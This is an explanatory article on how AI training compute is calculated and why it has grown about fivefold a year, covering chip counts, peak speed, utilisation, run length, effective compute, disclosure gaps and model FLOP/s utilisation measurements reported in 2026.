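# Training compute growth and the throughput, utilisation and run length of AI clusters

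## Training compute as chips, speed, utilisation and time

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

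A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run sets those numbers. The developer's software feeds the network a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It then repeats the process with the next batch. For a language model, the examples consist of tokens, which are fragments of text about as long as a short word, and the task is to predict the next token. Pre-training, the stage that uses the most compute, takes weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses.

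Developers do this work on accelerators, chips that perform many multiplications and additions at once. Most are either graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100, or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A cluster is a large group of accelerators networked to work on one job. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips exchange results at every training step. Pre-training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

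Forecasters track training compute because it is a useful predictor of how good a model will be. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as a power of the compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and the relation held across eight orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, describes compute as "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have" and attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to scale. The European Union's AI Act also uses compute, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risk. *Measuring Training Compute*,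 a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, accepts the figure as a useful proxy until better measures mature. The proxy has become less reliable because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of the gains since early 2025 have come from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use.

### The identity and a worked example

The total follows from four quantities:

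C = N × P × U × T

Training compute is C = N × P × U × T, where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, P the peak performance of each chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), U the utilisation and T the run length in seconds. Peak performance is the most a chip could deliver in a stated number format. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that goes into useful training operations. The formula holds by definition. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, companies can use the same formula to estimate their own training compute. If the number of chips changes during a run, the company applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

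Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of one H100 on 16-bit numbers. Together the chips could perform 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilisation they deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s to the model. A run of 90 days lasts 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds, so

C = 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

One such chip at the same utilisation would need about 24,600 years for the example run. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 in 2023. The example run therefore uses about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3 and 15 times as much as GPT-4. The largest known run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

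Outsiders rarely know all four factors. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its model database, works through the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI image model. OpenAI disclosed that training took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s, which gives N × T. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30 percent, which gave a total of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Guessing the utilisation adds limited error, since large distributed runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent. Uncertainty about the number format can add more. For another model, MedBERT, Epoch AI estimates that not knowing the format, or whether the run used the chip's specialised matrix circuits, could change the result by a factor of four.

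The factors are multiplied together, so 200,000 chips running for 45 days yield the same total compute as 100,000 chips running for 90 days, if speed and utilisation are the same. Whether a developer can double N without changing U depends on engineering and cannot be derived from the formula.

### Counting from the model's side

Someone who knows the model but not the hardware can count the operations directly. For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the rule is

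C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The factor of six is the number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the network multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on its inputs, which is needed to correct the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four FLOP per parameter.

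The European Commission applies the rule to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same rule, the example cluster's 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough to train a dense model with one trillion parameters on about 52 trillion tokens.

The rule leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of text the model considers at once. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because it is small when the context is short relative to the width of the network, but it is not always negligible. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count that also includes the tables that turn tokens into numbers. This count exceeds the rule's estimate by 12 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and by 20 percent for the 70-billion version. These errors are small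 compared with growth in training compute of several hundred percent a year.

Other kinds of training need an adjusted count. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so the product includes only those active parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from their scores, adds forward passes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the usual six FLOP plus one pass to generate the answers and one for a reference copy of the model to evaluate them, for a total of about ten FLOP per parameter per token.

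Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the details, because it does not require guessing the utilisation. Utilisation can also be calculated by combining the two methods. If the developer in the example published its parameters, tokens, chips and dates, a reader could divide 6 × parameters × tokens by N × P × T to get the 40 percent.

### How growth factors combine

Suppose that a year later the developer has twice as many chips, each 1.5 times as fast, keeps utilisation at 40 percent and trains for 1.25 times as long. Training compute is the product of these four quantities, so its annual growth factor (the multiple by which it grows in a year) is the product of theirs, 2 × 1.5 × 1 × 1.25 = 3.75. The new run uses about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

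Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so each factor's share of the growth can be calculated. The natural logarithms of 2, 1.5, 1 and 1.25 are 0.693, 0.405, 0 and 0.223, which add up to 1.322, the logarithm of 3.75. Extra chips account for 52 percent of the growth, faster chips for 31 percent and the longer run for 17 percent. Utilisation affects the level of C but contributes nothing to its growth here because it stayed the same. Epoch AI uses this method to break down the growth it measures in real training runs.

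Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 in three equivalent forms: 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The growth rate, g, is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, and a quantity growing at rate g doubles every ln 2 ÷ g years. For a factor of 5, g is 1.609, so the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 1.609 = 0.431 years, or 5.2 months.

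| Growth factor per year | Growth rate g | Doubling time (months) | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.41 | 20.5 | 0.18 |
| 2x | 0.69 | 12.0 | 0.30 |
| 3x | 1.10 | 7.6 | 0.48 |
| 4x | 1.39 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 5x | 1.61 | 5.2 | 0.70 |
| 10x | 2.30 | 3.6 | 1.00 |

Over five years, growth of 4x a year multiplies training compute by about 1,000 and growth of 5x a year by about 3,100, but over shorter spans the two rates are hard to tell apart. Epoch AI projected the compute of the largest model forward from GPT-3 in May 2020. For March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, the projection gave 1 × 10^25 FLOP at 4x a year and 3 × 10^25 at 5x, and the estimate for GPT-4 itself is 2 × 10^25. For that December, when Google's Gemini Ultra appeared, it gave 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, and the estimate for the model is 5 × 10^25. Both estimates fall between the two projections, but the fit is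 weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 rests on secondhand reporting, and Epoch AI classes it as "speculative", meaning the true value could differ by a factor of about 30 either way.

### Peak, throughput and the total for one run

A cluster's peak performance, its throughput and the compute of a single training run are different quantities, though news about AI hardware often conflates them. In the example, the peak is 10^20 FLOP/s, which depends only on the chips and the number format. The throughput is the rate the cluster actually delivers to training, 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Both are rates, whereas the training compute of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP is a total that also depends on the length of the run.

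The rate and the amount are easy to confuse because writers use "flops" for both. An older unit, the petaflop/s-day, sounds like a rate but is an amount. It equals 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The example run comes to 3.6 million petaflop/s-days.

The size quoted for a data centre is usually its peak computing capacity. Epoch AI puts the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing capacity of that many H100 chips. This is about 15 times the capacity of the example cluster, but an owner can divide a site among many jobs, so no one has necessarily trained a model with 15 times the compute. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. The example cluster could complete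 about five a month.

A final training run also uses less compute than the developer's whole effort to produce the model. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that its development as a whole, including experiments, probably used more. What counts as training compute is partly a convention. For models that may pose systemic risk, the European Commission asks companies to include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they discard, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count all 100. Failed experiments and safety evaluations are excluded.

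### Effective compute

The identity gives only the number of operations, so two developers can each use 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and end up with models of very different quality if one has a better network design or cleaner data. It therefore leaves out algorithmic progress, which is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Speeding up the traffic between chips raises U, but a design that learns as much from half the tokens changes none of N, P, U and T, because the cluster still performs the same number of operations in 90 days and produces a better model with them.

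Forecasters combine gains from training compute and from better algorithms in one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a reference year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines growth in effective compute as the increase in training compute that would be needed to match a given performance if algorithms had not improved. The idea goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which compares training a model in 2018 with scaling up 2012 methods until they reached the same capability.

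If algorithms need a third as much compute each year for the same result, the example cluster still performs 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days a year later, but its effective compute, measured against the first year's algorithms, is 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If hardware and run length also increase compute by 3.75x, effective compute grows by 3.75 × 3 = 11.25x. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same product from different factors: 1.5x a year from more computing power per dollar, 2.5x from higher spending and 3x from better algorithms. The paper rounds this down to 10x and stresses that the uncertainties in the factors compound.

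The algorithmic factor is the hardest to estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a scaling law to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. In their model, better algorithms have the same effect as enlarging the network and the dataset, each at its own exponential rate. Since compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, the two growth rates add to give the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 12 months, effective compute would double every six. Their central estimate is that algorithms alone double effective compute about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, or growth of between 1.8x and 5.3x a year.

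A single multiplier also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, keeps effective compute as a useful simplification but gives the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed for a network of 10^5 parameters and cuts it tenfold for one of 10^15. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the fixed number with a function f(C): a new algorithm with compute C ÷ f(C) matches the old one with compute C. If f rises with C, the same new algorithm shows larger efficiency gains over the old one in larger runs, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on continued growth in hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability proportionally only up to a ceiling set by training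 compute, so capability eventually stops rising if compute is held constant.

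## What has driven training compute growth since 2018

Since 2018, developers have increased training compute by using more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. The number of chips has probably contributed most. Epoch AI estimated the three contributions by measuring growth in the number of chips, their peak speed and the run length for frontier models in its database. It defines frontier models as those that were among the ten with the most training compute when they came out.

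For each quantity Epoch AI fitted a log-linear model, which is a straight line through the logarithm of the quantity plotted against time:

ln y = a + g × t

Here y is the quantity (the number of chips, for example), t is the date in years, a is a constant and g is the growth rate. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year lies on such a line. Epoch AI then used bootstrapping to see how much the results depend on the particular models in the sample. It refitted the lines to 500 new sets of models, each drawn at random from the original set with repeats allowed. The table gives the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results, and the middle 80 percent lie between them.

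| Quantity | 10th percentile | Median growth per year | 90th percentile | Logarithm of median | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 1.36x | 1.41x | 1.48x | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.50x | 1.69x | 1.91x | 0.525 | 41% |
| Run length | 1.37x | 1.53x | 1.71x | 0.425 | 33% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 3.74x | 4.17x | 4.62x | 1.428 | |

Each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms, 1.294. The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. Epoch AI calculated the shares separately in each of its 500 samples, and the median share for the number of chips was 40 percent.

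Extra chips probably contributed more than longer training runs, but this is not certain because the ranges for the two overlap. When Epoch AI used only the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest, the share attributed to the number of chips rose to 48 percent, though it found no statistically significant differences between samples of five, ten and fifteen. When it started the analysis in 2017, it found that chip speed grew 1.6x a year instead of 1.4x.

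More chips and longer training runs, both of which developers have to pay for, together account for 73 percent of the growth. A calculation based on costs gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5x a year while training compute rises 5x, so higher spending accounts for 78 percent of the growth (ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5) and cheaper computation for the rest. The two calculations divide the growth slightly differently because a faster chip usually costs more than the one it replaces.

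### Why the three factors multiply to less than the total

The three medians multiply to about 3.6x a year (1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53), but training compute grew 4.17x a year. If utilisation stayed the same, the two numbers should agree, because training compute is the product of these three factors and utilisation. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data. Some developers disclose the type of chip but not the number, and others disclose the number but not the run length, so each trend is fitted to a different set of models.

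An undisclosed chip count can lower the estimated growth rate. Suppose three models used 1,000 chips in 2019, 2,000 in 2021 and 16,000 in 2023. A line fitted to the logarithms of all three counts gives growth of 2x a year. If the developer of the 2023 model doesn't disclose its chip count, a line through the other two gives 1.4x. The developer may still disclose the model's total compute, and the model then raises the trend in compute but not the trend in chips.

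Fitting every line to the same set of models would remove the discrepancy, because the least-squares slopes for the logarithms of speed, number and time would add up exactly to the slope for the logarithm of their product. Epoch AI therefore multiplied the three figures together for each model that had all of them, and fitted one line to the results. The product grew 4.27x a year, with an 80 percent range of 3.58x to 4.93x. The difference from the 4.17x for training compute was not statistically significant.

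This product leaves out utilisation. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, and excluded them because the sample was small and the trend slight. Among those models, utilisation rose by about 1.1x a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. Including it would have attributed about 7 percent of the growth to utilisation. Multiplying the 3.6x by 1.1 would raise it to 4.0x, but the different samples are enough to explain the gap, since the product for models with complete data reaches 4.27x without utilisation. The range around 4.27x is still wide enough to allow for a small rise in utilisation.

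### Comparing clusters with the runs they could host

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They counted a group of AI chips on one campus as a supercomputer if it had at least 1 percent of the peak performance of the leading system at the time.

Peak performance on 16-bit numbers grew 2.5x a year among systems that ranked in the world's ten most powerful when they started operating. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6x a year. In January 2019 the system with the most chips was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 Nvidia V100s. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had about seven times as many chips as Summit, and each was about eight times as fast,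 so its peak performance was 57 times as high. That is slower growth than 2.5x a year because Summit was exceptionally large for its time. Summit also ran many kinds of scientific workloads, whereas companies built the later machines largely to train and run commercial AI models.

Pilz and colleagues compared training compute only with company-owned clusters, because companies carried out nearly all of the largest training runs. The peak performance of the leading company clusters grew 3.0x a year, as the number of chips grew 1.83x a year and the speed per chip grew 1.65x. For speed, they used the fastest of the 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit formats that each chip supports, because Epoch AI's database gives the total operations in a training run but not their format.

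They then calculated how powerful a cluster each of the largest runs needed. Rearranging the formula for training compute gives

required peak = C ÷ (T × U).

Pilz and colleagues assumed a utilisation of 40 percent for every run. For the example run, the formula gives the example cluster's peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. If a developer had not disclosed the run length, they estimated it from the trend among large models. They subtracted the run length from the publication date to estimate when training started, so that they could compare each run with the clusters that existed then.

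The required peak grew 3.4x a year, compared with 3.0x for the leading industry clusters. If the two grew at the same rate, a gap at least this large would still appear about 18 percent of the time (p = 0.18), though this does not prove that the rates are equal. If both central estimates are right, the required peak grew (3.4 ÷ 3.0)^6 ≈ 2.1 times as much as the clusters did over six years.

Throughout the period, the largest industry clusters had about ten times the peak performance that the largest final runs needed. Some of the extra capacity went to experiments before the final run, which the calculation excludes, and the company with the largest cluster did not always do the largest run. The tenfold margin is probably too high, because the calculation uses 8-bit performance even for years when most developers trained on 16-bit numbers. An H100's peak performance is about twice as high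 in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the margin for a 16-bit run on H100s would be about fivefold.

### How longer runs close the gap

Training compute for frontier models grew 4.2x a year between 2018 and 2024, while the computing power of industry clusters grew 3.0x a year. Longer training runs make up the difference. Pilz and colleagues use an estimate that run length grew 1.4x a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2. Over six years, these rates make clusters 729 times as powerful, runs about 7.5 times as long, and training compute about 5,500 times as large.

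These figures agree less closely than they appear to. Multiplying the growth in the required peak by the growth in run length gives 3.4 × 1.4 ≈ 4.8x a year for training compute. This is above 4.2x but within Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 3.6x to 4.9x for the trend since 2018.

In the cluster data, the number of chips accounts for 42 percent of the growth, chip speed for 35 percent and run length for 23 percent, based on the logarithms of their growth factors (1.83, 1.65 and 1.4). Epoch AI's data on individual models gave 41, 27 and 33 percent. The two estimates are similar for the number of chips but differ for chip speed and run length. They are not fully independent, because Pilz and colleagues took some of their clusters and all of their training runs from Epoch AI's data.

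Part of the 1.65x annual growth in chip speed comes from chips that support 8-bit training, because operations on shorter numbers are faster. On 16-bit numbers alone, speed per chip in industry clusters grew 1.50x a year and total peak performance grew 2.69x. Longer runs would raise that to 2.69 × 1.4 ≈ 3.8x a year, short of the 4.2x growth in training compute. These factors therefore match 4.2x only if developers used the faster formats as chips began to support them, and Pilz and colleagues could not establish when 8-bit training became widespread.

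### What if utilisation was not 40 percent?

Any fixed error in the assumed utilisation changes how large a cluster each run appears to need, but the required peak still grows 3.4x a year. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds from data on past models that GPUs delivered a nearly constant 27 percent or so of their peak during training, lower than the 40 percent Pilz and colleagues assumed. At 27 percent, each run would have needed 40 ÷ 27 ≈ 1.5 times the peak they calculated, and the largest clusters would have been about seven times as powerful as necessary instead of ten. At 50 percent, the largest clusters would have been 12.5 times as powerful as necessary.

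If utilisation rose 1.1x a year, as it did in Epoch AI's 22 models, the required peak grew only 3.4 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 3.1x a year, almost the same rate as the clusters. If utilisation fell by 5 percent a year because larger clusters are harder to keep busy, the required peak grew 3.6x a year. Comparing clusters with runs therefore does not show whether utilisation has improved, because a modest change in either direction fits the data.

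An error in run length would have the same effect, since the formula divides training compute by the product of run length and utilisation. If run length grew 1.53x a year, as in Epoch AI's decomposition, instead of 1.4x, the required peak for the same training compute would have grown 3.4 × 1.4 ÷ 1.53 ≈ 3.1x a year. Either correction would remove most of the apparent difference between clusters and runs. With both, the required peak would have grown about 2.8x a year, more slowly than the clusters.

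Gaps in the list of clusters are harder to correct. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. They identified a cluster that the developer used or plausibly could have used for about half of the 25 largest training runs, and found official confirmation for only a third. They found no match for OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A missing cluster larger than those on the list would increase the tenfold margin. Omitting a large cluster from 2019 would make growth look too fast, while omitting one from 2025 would make it look too slow.

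### The trend in late 2026

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. Among the five largest models at any time, it has risen about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5x a year. Epoch AI found the same rate for the ten largest language models from mid-2020 to May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 3.1x to 7.3x.

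The 5x and the 4.17x in the decomposition cover different models and periods, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that growth has accelerated. Epoch AI has published quite different growth rates from the same database, as the following selection shows.

| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models in all fields | Since 2010 | 4.4x |
| Ten largest in any field, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x |
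| Ten largest in any field, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x |
| Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5x |

The AlphaGo systems, Google DeepMind's Go-playing programs, used most of their training compute to simulate games. They needed so much compute for their time that including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Epoch AI prefers to exclude them as atypical. The 9.5x growth rate for language models includes the years when they were small and catching up with the largest systems in other fields. They had caught up by about 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and growth among the largest language models then slowed to about 5x.

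Growth among frontier models of all kinds was also faster before 2018. One possible explanation is that researchers had been running small experiments on a fraction of the available hardware. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, at around 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI considers this explanation plausible but is not confident in it. It estimates that the slowdown began between late 2016 and August 2019.

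Recent data on clusters are broadly consistent with training compute growing 5x a year. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year. If training runs also kept lengthening by 1.4x a year, training compute would grow about 4.6x a year. The capacity record was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, when Colossus held it, and 1.5 million on the dashboard of November 2026.

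This record covers only about two years, and a site's capacity is a weak guide to the size of any one run. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2, the current record holder: its owner SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic. H100-equivalents also combine the number of chips with their speed, so the record does not show how much of the growth came from each. The average of 5x since 2020 could also hide a recent slowdown, because one slow year at the end would barely change a line fitted to six years of data.

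### What missing disclosure does to the trend

Developers now publish little about how they train the most advanced closed models, which customers can use but not download. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public information on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. All 35 systems with downloadable weights (the parameters learned in training) had an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including all those from 2026. Costa selected the systems for an attempted analysis of compute and capability, so the proportions do not apply to all models, but the largest training runs of 2026 may well have no estimate.

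A fitted trend remains reliable if the models missing from the data are similar to those included. Costa thinks this is unlikely, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the weights are public. If the largest runs of 2026 are missing, smaller models take their places among the top five and the estimated growth is too low. The bias could be smaller if companies with unusually large runs are more willing to disclose them, and some do advertise their scale, as xAI did with Colossus.

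When Epoch AI does estimate the compute of a closed model, the error can be large. Its "confident" estimates are accurate within a factor of 3 and its "likely" ones within a factor of 10, while "speculative" ones may be off by a factor of 30. If a trend from one model in 2020 to another in 2026 shows growth of 5x a year, but the estimate for the later model is off by a factor of 3, the yearly figure is off by a factor of 3^(1/6) ≈ 1.2, so the true growth could be anywhere from 4.2x to 6.0x a year. An error of a factor of 30 widens the range to between 2.8x and 8.8x. Fitting the trend to many models reduces the effect of independent errors, but not of a mistaken assumption shared by every recent estimate, such as the wrong number format.

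The documentation of open models has different gaps. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases with public weights against 24 requirements from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores AI developers on disclosure. Only two releases met the requirement on compute for the final training run, and two met the requirement on development duration. The requirements are strict, and some developers had reported GPU-hours without enough detail to qualify. Newer releases were not more open about compute. Islam and Zaman compared each release with the previous one in its family and found six cases in which a developer newly met a compute requirement and ten in which it stopped meeting one.

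These results are compatible with Costa's finding that every open system in his sample had a compute estimate. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens requires no hardware details, and 37 of the 41 releases disclosed the size of their training data. That calculation doesn't show how many chips the developer used or for how long. The evidence for the recent growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much of it came from larger clusters and how much from longer runs.

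## Utilisation and what a perfectly used cluster would add

Developers usually report utilisation as model FLOP/s utilisation (MFU), a measure that Google researchers introduced in 2022 in their paper on the language model PaLM. For N chips that each have a peak of P FLOP/s,

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (N × P).

The top of the fraction is the cluster's throughput. Only the number of tokens per second is measured, since the FLOP per token follow from the model's design and P comes from the chip's data sheet. If the example cluster of 100,000 chips trains a dense model with one trillion parameters, each token takes 6 × 10^12 FLOP. Processing 6.7 million tokens a second then takes 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 40 percent of the peak of 10^20.

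A developer can keep adding chips or extend a run, but MFU cannot exceed 100 percent as long as P is the peak for the number format in use. Recent figures are far below that limit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) gives an MFU of 21 percent for pre-training Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, on Nvidia B300 chips.

### How the counting rule changes the figure

Developers who train the same model on the same chips at the same speed can report different MFUs if they count the FLOP per token differently. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3-style model on Nvidia GB200 chips, with sequences of 8,192 tokens. Multiplying by the parameters takes 45.0 billion FLOP per token, and attention, the step that compares tokens with one another, adds 12.9 billion. With both counted, MFU was 43.6 percent in 16-bit training.

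Hu's attention count covers every pair of tokens in a sequence, although a language model compares each token only with itself and earlier ones. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) counts only those pairs, about half the total, which would lower Hu's figure to 38.7 percent. Reflection leaves out attention, which would lower Hu's figure to 33.9 percent. The omission makes little difference for Beam's pre-training, where attention made up only about 2 percent of the operations.

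The training software can also get the count wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 288 GPUs at Nvidia that reported an MFU of 54 percent, apparently one of the best in the company's fleet. The model compressed each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the software counted the experts' work at the full width. The corrected figure was 18 percent. Such errors are most likely with new model designs, because someone has to update the counting formula for each one.

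### Hardware utilisation and the "GPU busy" reading

MFU includes only the operations that training requires in principle. Hardware utilisation also includes repeated work, most of which comes from recomputation. During the forward pass, a network produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Developers often discard them to save memory and recompute them during the backward pass. If they do this for the whole network, each token takes eight FLOP per parameter instead of six, so an MFU of 40 percent corresponds to a hardware utilisation of 53 percent. For PaLM, Google reported an MFU of 46.2 percent and a hardware utilisation of 57.8 percent.

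Pedersen and colleagues estimate hardware utilisation from two counters on the chip. They multiply the fraction of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are active by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. The method requires no knowledge of the model, and it revealed the miscounted job, for which the counters gave 26 percent. In tests on matrix multiplication alone, the estimate was typically one or two percentage points too high, because the chip also multiplies zeros used as padding. The circuits work on tiles of fixed size, and the software fills incomplete tiles at the edges of a matrix with these zeros.

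Standard monitoring tools report a different quantity as "GPU utilisation", the fraction of time in which the chip is running any program at all, however little arithmetic that program performs. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared this figure with MFU on six types of GPU. With one sequence per training step, MFU was about 1 percent, while the Nvidia chips showed 40 to 55 percent "utilisation". The AMD MI210 showed 100 percent at every batch size. A high "GPU utilisation" reading therefore does not mean that a cluster is close to its peak throughput.

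### From steady speed to the whole run

The 21 percent for Beam is the MFU during steady running. After each restart, the cluster took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of its normal speed, and these slow periods reduced the average MFU over all executed steps to 18 percent. That average doesn't account for time the cluster lost by performing no steps or repeating steps after a failure. Reflection accounts for these losses in a separate measure, goodput, which is the fraction of the run's total duration spent on steps that contributed to the final model. Goodput was 77.0 percent over the 21.9 days, which include 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes.

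Multiplying 18 percent by 77 percent gives about 14 percent of peak for the whole run. The total compute gives a similar figure, 12.8 percent. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In 21.9 days, the 6,144 chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at their 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s each.

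This whole-run figure is the correct U for estimating training compute from C = N × P × U × T, because T is the calendar length of the run. Using the steady 21 percent for all 21.9 days would overstate Beam's training compute by about 64 percent. If T covers only the hours of actual training, the correct U is the average over executed steps.

### Values reported in 2026

Other recent reports give higher figures than Reflection, but most cover short or selected periods. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) tested mixture-of-experts models of different sizes on B300 chips at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. They reported each model's highest observed rate and assigned tokens to experts at random, which keeps the load even. When the model chose the experts itself, as in real training, it ran about 1 percent slower in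 one configuration and 9 percent slower in another.

At the largest scale, *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 35 percent utilisation when training a model with about one trillion parameters on 12,288 chips from an unnamed vendor. This figure includes the time to restart after crashes, but not the time people took to diagnose them.

| Source | Chips | Number format | Averaging window | MFU against 16-bit peak |
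|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 6,144 B300 | 16-bit | Steady running | 21% |
| Reflection | 6,144 B300 | 16-bit | All executed steps | 18% |
| Zhai and colleagues | 12,288, unnamed vendor | 16-bit | Whole test run, with restarts | 35% |
| Tao and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 16 B300 | 16-bit | Best observed rate | 40% |
| Tao and colleagues, 296 billion parameters | 512 B300 | 16-bit | Best observed rate | 34% |
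| Tao and colleagues, 1.2 trillion parameters | 512 B300 | Mostly 8-bit | Best observed rate | 38% |
| Hu | 32 GB200 | 16-bit | Median of steps 40 to 100 | 44% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 608 jobs | 8 to 5,888 H100 per job | Not given per job | Mean of all jobs in two weeks | 25% |

Small models on a few chips can reach higher utilisation. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, reports 48 to 52 percent utilisation for models with 0.56 to 3.2 billion parameters on four H100s. Utilisation was much lower for the family's smallest model (160 million parameters) and its largest (6 billion).

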